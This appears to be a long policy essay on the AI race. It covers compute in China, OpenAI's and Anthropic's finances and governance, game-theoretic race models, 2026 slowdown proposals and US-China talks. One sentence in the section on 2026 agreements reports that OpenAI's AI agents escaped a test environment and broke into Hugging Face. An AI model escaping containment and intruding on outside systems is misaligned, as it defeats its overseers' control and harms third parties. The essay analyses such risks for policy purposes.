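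A country's largest site is a crude measure of its AI compute. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account by ServerNews of the Institute for Progress's research, puts the AI compute available to China at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, of which Horinger accounts for less than 2 per cent. The total could reach 8.8 million in 2027. About 65 per cent of that would come from chips designed in the United States, some of them in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent over the internet, so Washington could still cut off part of the supply.

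China's own chip industry cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI found that Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, however, Nvidia should get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each unit of memory, up from nearly three times today. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Huawei, relying on Chinese memory alone, would produce about 1 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers provide would raise that only to about 11 per cent.

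The gaps in hardware and revenue fit the slower of Sytsma's two routes to dominance, in which the leader spends its income on chips and data centres. In his model, a determined follower can usually still stop this even when the leader is five times as rich. The small gap in models is less reassuring about the faster route, because no one could see whether the lead had begun to reinforce itself until AI was doing much of its own research.

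## Why do companies that predict abundance compete for revenue?

In the United States, companies pay for most of the compute behind frontier AI. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI to make the world far richer, but both compete hard for customers and investors. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation, and its agreements with investors show how its financial plans changed.

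### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI (2019) explained that it had found the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it would need billions of dollars for compute, supercomputers and talented staff. To raise the money, it set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Everything beyond the cap belonged to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company.

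OpenAI's operating agreement warned investors that they could lose everything and that the company might never make a profit. It advised them to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure "what role money will play" after AGI. OpenAI was only expressing uncertainty, which is a much weaker claim than Musk's. The wording also protected the company, because investors who accepted it could hardly complain later about missing profits.

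OpenAI later planned to raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that the cap would have reached about 250 times the investment in 2030 and 9,540 times in 2050. Its author thinks a cap this generous makes sense mainly as a way to stop investors from owning an enormous share of the wealth that AGI creates.

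In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company and appoints its board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many competitors.

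The effect on the non-profit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI could owe its earliest investors, including Microsoft, at most about $100 billion. The table treats these investors' claims as the only ones that came before the non-profit's.

| OpenAI's total profits | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with 26 per cent of the shares |
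|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.8 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The non-profit gains from the change if total profits stay below about $135 billion and loses if they go higher, though later investors also had claims, which makes the true threshold higher. The non-profit gave up the most in the case OpenAI was founded to prepare for, where AGI makes profits very large. The last row uses a value that the journalist Garrison Lovely derived from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* to show how much was at stake.

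The non-profit also lost some control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, objected to an earlier draft because the new company's directors would no longer have a primary duty to the charitable mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the company's founding documents. The final version gave a safety committee power over the company. After the restructuring, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* reported that the committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff. Its guest Tyler Whitmer called the result "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

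### The AGI clause

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also had a clause about AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows it from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Microsoft could therefore profit from the products that paid for the research, but not from AGI itself.

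It was hard to define when AGI had arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is a lower bar than doing essentially all such work, and lawyers could argue over either standard for years. According to The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the roughly $100 billion in profits that it could owe its earliest investors.

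In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also won the right to sell products based on OpenAI's AGI through 2032, which 80,000 Hours counts among the non-profit's significant concessions. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, regardless of how its technology progresses. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

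Both sides gained some certainty by replacing AGI with calendar dates. They may still expect AGI, since a company that thought it might arrive in 2028 would have good reason to avoid a legal dispute over the exact day. But the new arrangement does not return AGI to the non-profit's control, as the original would have.

### What the revenue pays for

Companies that predict abundance argue that revenue pays for the compute and staff that keep a developer at the frontier, and that being at the frontier gives the developer influence over how the industry and governments handle AI.

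OpenAI's figures support the claim about compute. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reports that its annualised revenue grew from $6 billion to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt at both points. If that ratio holds, OpenAI needs more compute to increase its revenue, and it needs money from customers or investors to pay for that compute.

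The next table compares the two companies in late 2026. OpenAI's figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic's revenue and valuation come from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and its future commitments come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

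| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |
| Commitments, nearly all for compute | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | $901 billion, of which $452 billion by the end of 2030 |
| Value at latest share sale | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, companies usually annualise revenue by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. Investors had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, partly because they counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does, but the actual figure was close to $50 billion.

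Anthropic's customers already cover most of its costs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, about the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering, Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $132 billion. So it had little need for new investors to cover that year's costs.

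These companies need revenue to pay the bills that come later. If Anthropic pays the $452 billion evenly over four years, it will spend about $110 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue today. OpenAI would have to pay about $190 billion a year, nearly four times its revenue. City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO* reported in the spring that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had warned colleagues that the company might struggle to pay for future compute unless revenue grew faster. She and Altman nevertheless said they agreed on "buying as much compute as we can".

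Anthropic owes most of this money to its cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity, so it must now keep growing even if its leaders would prefer not to. Contracts like these make revenue necessary for a company's survival, even if it first sought revenue to serve its mission.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was the largest in history. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists compute, infrastructure, and hiring and keeping staff among Anthropic's stated uses for the money. In a separate deal, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of mostly non-voting shares. They include Nvidia and Anthropic's competitor Google, which put in $10 billion each, so some of this money will return to the investors as payment for chips and cloud services.

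### The argument from influence

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic has made a similar case from the start. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) reported Anthropic's belief that a company cannot lead on safety without building advanced models, since some dangers appear only in capable systems. Anthropic states in its constitution for Claude that commercial success lets it study frontier models and influence policy and industry norms, but that it must be willing to give up that success whenever its mission requires it.

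Anthropic also hopes to change what its competitors do. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be the safest. One reason this might work, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is that businesses want models they can control and understand, which are also the kind needed to avoid disaster (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025).

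Nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic, so the evidence for its influence is indirect. The best example is a policy it published in September 2023, which tied the development of more dangerous models to specific safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because the British government had also asked developers for such policies before an international summit that November. Claude had been on sale for only six months when Anthropic's policy came out, so revenue had little to do with the policy's influence.

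There is less evidence that companies now compete on safety. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic's current policy describes some future safeguards as difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. If a race to the top on safety were working well, collective action would be less necessary. Anthropic's sales don't settle the matter either, because they have grown mainly through Claude Code, its programming tool, which customers may choose because it writes good code. Better evidence would be customers leaving a developer after a safety failure for a competitor whose models were no more capable.

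Anthropic's commercial success has not given it much power over the US government. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that the administration restricted Anthropic's government business after the company opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. One court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also could not resist the order that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Its revenue probably did make it easier to refuse the government's terms, since a company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

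Anthropic has also tried to influence legislation. A federal AI bill it drafted leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger than a similar proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The draft shows that Anthropic is trying to influence policy, but to show that its influence helps, the company would have to get rules passed that cost it money and that other developers had opposed.

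People without revenue can influence the industry too. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that his message started a debate across the industry, and that Amodei responded with an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. Coxon's experience at a frontier company did make people more likely to listen, though.

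A successful company also puts pressure on its competitors. Hindustan Times describes OpenAI as having spent much of 2026 catching up with Anthropic, which had pulled ahead in coding and productivity tools. So the race that Anthropic wants to influence is partly a response to its own success. The argument from influence works only if a company does more to make its competitors careful than to make them hurry.

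### An argument that any competitor could use

Any developer that thinks itself more responsible than the others can reason that it would be better for it to be ahead, that staying ahead takes compute, and that compute takes revenue. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that its leaders took safety seriously enough, although OpenAI had justified its own place at the cutting edge on similar grounds. In a round-up of critics, The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun's view that Amodei thinks survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors do.

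Under this argument, a company should go faster whenever a competitor does, without limit. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also finds that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow development unless the whole industry does.

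Amodei has compared recent progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now go at 200, and said Anthropic was choosing to drive at about 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build the model in the right way. This is a limit, but a company that always drives at 45 per cent of its top speed will still go twice as fast each time the top speed doubles. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

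To set a real limit, a company would have to state the conditions under which it would stop regardless of what its competitors did. Amodei came close to setting one on the day the shares began trading, when he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and will stay under human control. That promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's plan to wait for the rest of the industry, because the company could not keep to both if it lost confidence in a model while its competitors kept going.

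In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety. By May 2025, Not For Private Gain could not tell whether this commitment would survive the restructuring. OpenAI has made smaller commercial sacrifices since then. It cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to meet the company's safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. This is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't decide every release, though the company was soon selling GPT-6.2.

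### Self-interest

Some critics think the argument about influence mostly serves the people who make it. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, compares OpenAI to start-ups such as Uber and WeWork, which spent investors' money for years while promising to remake an industry. Anthropic's old allies in AI safety have become some of its harshest opponents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

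The people making the argument have also become very rich. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns more than $20 billion of its shares. Their financial interest is a reason to scrutinize the argument more closely, but the argument could still be true.

Anthropic defends itself partly by pointing to its legal structure. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic's shares, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The sceptical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) explains that the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so ordinary shareholders cannot force the company to put profit first. But nobody can force the founders to put safety first, and they could dissolve the trust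 if all seven founders agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard legal scholar, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model.

The column compares Anthropic's promise with Google's early motto, "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google went public, US regulators charged it with deceiving users about their privacy, and it settled without admitting wrongdoing. Google is a single, fairly mild precedent, but its founders also kept voting control, so founder control does not by itself keep a company to its principles.

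### Disbelief, or money while it still counts

A company that predicts abundance while raising billions may not believe its own prediction, or it may believe it and want money now to help shape what comes afterwards. Both kinds of company would sell shares and chase customers, so what distinguishes them is their choices about money far in the future.

Anthropic's contracts show that it and its suppliers expect dollars to matter for a long time. About half of its $901 billion in commitments is due after 2030, and some of the contracts run for ten years. It owes $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, though Musk expects money to be irrelevant by 2036. A supplier who shared his view would want payment sooner, or in something other than dollars. The contracts are evidence against the claim that money will disappear, but not against a forecast of cheap goods, because data centres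 would still have a price in a very rich economy.

The cap that OpenAI removed would have limited investors' profits mainly if the company succeeded on an enormous scale. Like the pledge that Acemoglu proposed to Musk, it would have cost almost nothing to investors who thought money would be useless by then. OpenAI's investors preferred ordinary shares, which suggests that they expected to have a use for the profits. However, some of the earliest investors might have reached the cap through ordinary commercial success, and ordinary shares are also easier to sell.

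Anthropic's share sale is consistent with its leaders wanting money for influence. Existing shareholders sold only about 2 per cent of the shares on offer, so nearly all the proceeds went to the company, which plans to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future. The founders gave up part of their claim on profits but kept voting control. However, founders who expected the price to rise, or who liked being in charge, would have done the same.

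A promise to share profits above some very high level would be a better test, because it would leave a company free to spend on compute and influence throughout the transition and would cost its owners money only after extraordinary success. OpenAI made such a promise in 2019 and withdrew it six years later. Anthropic's shares have no cap, although many of its employees have pledged shares to charity. Developers can answer that investors would move their money to a competitor offering unlimited returns. If they are right, competition for capital can stop even leaders who believe their predictions of abundance from making or keeping a promise that would show it.

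## Is a larger share worth the risks of racing for it?

Companies and countries that feel unable to slow down may take risks that none of them wants. A bad enough disaster would destroy the abundance they are competing for, so the case for racing depends on how much a larger share of it is worth. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people greatly overestimate the value of a larger share.

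### Drexler's Paretotopia

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, asked his audience to picture two parties who each own half of a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by 50 per cent, they are still in conflict, because one party could take 90 per cent and leave the other with less than a third of what it had. But if the stock grows a thousandfold, a party left with a tenth of it still has 200 times what it had before.

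Drexler calls the outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. Under logarithmic utility, a party that keeps half of the thousandfold stock gains about ten doublings of its income. Taking 90 per cent instead would add less than one more. The attempt would also provoke resistance and perhaps war, so Drexler thinks anyone who tries to take everything should expect to end up worse off than if they had shared.

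He suspects the formula even exaggerates the value of the larger share. In a later AI Prospects article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he notes that most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than about going from $100 million to $200 million.

The argument works only if people see the whole expansion coming and make one decision about it. If the economy grows by 20 per cent a year, a bloc that raises its share of output from 50 to 60 per cent gains as much as it would from a year of growth. A government that looks one year ahead therefore has a strong reason to fight for a larger share, even though 34 years of such growth would make its people 500 times richer without a fight. Drexler accepts that a series of small decisions differs from a single large one.

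### A race in numbers

Suppose two blocs each have an income of 1 today. If they cooperate, each gets 500. If they race, the winner gets 900 and the loser gets 100. With these invented figures, we can calculate how much risk a bloc should accept.

If we ignore the risk of catastrophe, a race at even odds gives an average income of 500, the same as sharing. But under logarithmic utility, tripling an income adds as much wellbeing as cutting it to a third takes away. The winner's 900 is three times 300 and the loser's 100 is a third of it, so the race is only as good as a guaranteed 300. A bloc would need a 73 per cent chance of winning for even a perfectly safe race to be better than sharing.

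Now suppose that a bloc is certain to win unless racing causes a catastrophe, which would leave its income at 1. The natural logarithms of 1, 500 and 900 are 0, 6.21 and 6.80. If p is the probability of catastrophe, racing beats sharing only if

(1 − p) × 6.80 > 6.21

which means that p must be below about 9 per cent. If value is simply proportional to income, the condition is (1 − p) × 900 + p > 500, and the bloc should accept a risk of up to 44 per cent.

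Extinction is worse than returning to today's income. People accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road, so extinction should not be treated as an income of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would make any chance of extinction unacceptable whatever the gain. A more realistic method values life by what people pay for safety. American regulators' figures imply that an extra year of life is worth roughly six times what a person spends in a year. With logarithmic utility, that puts a year of life at today's income about six units above death, and the limit becomes 0.59 ÷ 12.80, or about 5 per cent.

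Extinction is also permanent, while the winner's lead might fade as others copy its technology. The last row of the table assumes that the loser catches up after 50 years, so both blocs then have 500, and that extinction would take away 500 years of life.

| What catastrophe means | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility (%) | Highest acceptable risk, value proportional to income (%) |
|---|---|---|
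| Income returns to today's level | 9 | 44 |
| Everyone dies | 5 | 44 |
| Everyone dies, and the winner's lead would have lasted 50 years | 0.5 | 7 |

These limits count only the racing bloc's own people. Extinction would also kill everyone in countries that had nothing to gain from its victory.

### What if influence is the prize?

Someone who cares about influence over the future may not accept Drexler's reasoning. In the example, the winner gets 90 per cent of the total, and each partner in a sharing agreement gets 50 per cent. A government that values only its share, and counts catastrophe as a share of zero, will accept up to a 44 per cent risk of catastrophe for the chance to win. Growth does not lower this limit, because the shares stay the same whether the total is 2 or 1,000.

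Some leaders talk as if they think this way. When President Trump met AI executives at the White House in September 2026, he said of the competition with China that "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, argues that companies and governments really want the power to decide who gets the benefits of superintelligence and how people use it.

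The essay's main objection to racing is that nobody could control a superintelligence, so the winner would not hold the power it had raced for. If that is right, much of what the racers count as victory would be a catastrophe. Citizens may also value influence less than their leaders do. If an agreement raised a person's income 500-fold, their daily life would improve little more if their government also got to decide who may mine the asteroids.

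Racing out of fear is harder to argue against than racing out of ambition. A bloc may want a large share only because a much stronger rival could take away everything it has. Drexler thinks the answer is defences so good that one side's wealth no longer threatens the other. He calls such a world technically possible but says current policy debates do not treat it as credible. A frightened government would want to see those defences before it stopped racing.

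### When the rival may race anyway

The comparison between sharing and racing also assumes that the other bloc will share. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one bloc races and 20 per cent if both do. Suppose also that a bloc racing alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, which returns both blocs to an income of 1. The table shows the certain income that would be as good for the first bloc as each of its prospects, assuming logarithmic utility.

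| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First bloc holds back | 500 | 63 |
| First bloc races | 456 | 96 |

The first bloc should do whatever its rival does, although if both race, they end up far worse off than if neither had. Each bloc's choice therefore depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. If value is proportional to income, trust does not help, because each bloc does better by racing whatever the other does. The blocs are then in a prisoner's dilemma, like Maresca's savers.

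*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. One situation in the model, called Trust, resembles the table. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it did before, but cutting off the follower's chips does not end it.

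A bloc that is sure it will lose unless it races will accept much more risk. It compares 900 with 100, so under logarithmic utility it will accept a risk of up to 32 per cent, or 17 per cent if catastrophe means extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns, though without the arithmetic, that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

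An agreement would reduce that fear only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. The New Indian Express column compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered explosions in the air, under water and in space, but left out underground ones because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside could tell the difference, but each government would have to let them in.

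### The safety race model

Mutual distrust can lead competitors to neglect safety even if all of them fear a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how much they would neglect it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The enmity e is 0 if a team does not mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

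Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x ÷ µ. Winning instead of watching a rival succeed is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, and in those cases it has added x to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or when s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

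The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The next table gives the resulting chances of disaster.

| Situation | Teams know nothing (%) | Teams know their own capability (%) | Teams know everyone's capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
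| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

The danger usually rises with the number of teams and falls when there is less enmity between them. It also falls when µ is high, because cutting corners then helps a team much less than skill does. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

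The model can also be used to test Drexler's argument. In the example of two blocs, a rival's victory is worth 4.61 under logarithmic utility and one's own is worth 6.80, so e is 1 − 4.61 ÷ 6.80, or 0.32. If value is proportional to income, e is 0.89. With µ = 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 23 per cent when e is 0.32 and 72 per cent when e is 0.89. If disaster means extinction, e falls to 0.17 under logarithmic utility, and both teams take every precaution. Abundance would therefore make the race much safer, provided the racers cared about wellbeing and understood the danger.

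The teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are, but real developers may underestimate the danger and cut more corners. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its cheating. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. OpenAI's old promise to merge with a like-minded rival would have reduced the number of teams.

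### How much slower would a common rule be?

Newer models let competitors change speed during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. They risk a disaster whenever the better firm's technology exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily. Firms are more likely to pace themselves if they are patient or the technology is more dangerous. Small risks do not stop them from racing forever. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, presumably because a firm cannot respond to cheating it cannot see. So secrecy may make a single race safer but a lasting agreement harder to maintain.

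*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but riskier. People who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. The participants had far less to lose than a government or an AI company, but the result supports the worry that a follower will take the worst risks.

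Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much a race speeds up development. The paper considers three labs that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much compute they may devote to capabilities research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4 per cent. If all three keep racing but raise the share of their compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance is still 54 per cent.

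Two forces drive the labs to race. Each lab bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would also hurt its rivals, and each has a better chance of winning the commercial prize if it finishes first. Gan finds that the prize matters more when the danger is high. This result partly reflects his assumptions, because he set the strength of competition so that his labs would race at a speed he had assumed. When the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the prize accounts for somewhat less than half of the extra danger, based on an average of the results from removing the two forces in each order.

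The benefit of slowing down depends on what people learn in the extra time. In Gan's model, each month of safety research cuts all later danger by about 8 per cent. He fitted that number to a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project rather than measuring it. If safety research taught nothing, going slower would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer.

Gan also finds that labs would slow down if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. But in practice, labs publish late and keep some of their work secret, and American developers try to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

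### What company leaders agreed to in 2026

Support for slowing down grew during the summer of 2026. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of automated AI research. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and code.

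Amodei (2026) followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek agreement with China.

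Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit the evaluators, and Anthropic has since begun working with some of them, but nobody committed to a speed.

Musk had already made a different proposal in his July interview with The Economist, that leading labs, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect each other's newest models before release and report any dangers to both Washington and Beijing. Rivals have the skill to find problems and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn from the models. The inspection would also come after training, when a developer may already be using the model internally. Hassabis suggested an industry standards body that would test models before release. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, it could eventually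 coordinate a slowdown.

On 29 September six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the deal "morally binding". Amodei called it only a start. The accord sets no penalties, and no Chinese company signed it. It also does not limit the compute each company can devote to capability research, so Gan expects it at best to make the race safer without slowing it.

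In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would fill some of these gaps. The law would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and require testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most advanced AI first. Anthropic has taken some first steps voluntarily, but only a law could bind competitors that refuse to cooperate.

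### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies on 18 September. They argue that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an agreement among competitors, and that slower progress gives customers less for their money. The filing does not establish whether such an agreement existed, and public support for one rival's essay is weaker evidence of a deal than a signed commitment to limit research would be.

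The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. In Gan's model, slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because a lab's rivals slow only part of the way. The more effective option therefore needs the government.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can let evaluators in without an exemption, but jointly limiting research would be legally riskier. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

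Critics also doubt the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would protect Anthropic from new competitors that could not afford to comply. Any rule with high fixed costs carries this danger. A limit only on companies with billions of dollars' worth of compute would leave small competitors alone, though it would also reduce competition among the leaders.

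### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments at first reacted badly to the call to slow down. Trump answered that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. That suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on chips. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down while the United States tries to widen its lead.

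Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Common testing before release is harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself is harder still. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

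The talks have moved further than the first reactions suggested. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

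A promise about military decisions would not slow the development of AI, and neither side can hold the other to it without a written text. The incident channel does not require either government to give anything up, but it could change how they race. In the Leuven model, a follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and reports of accidents on the other side might convince it of that.
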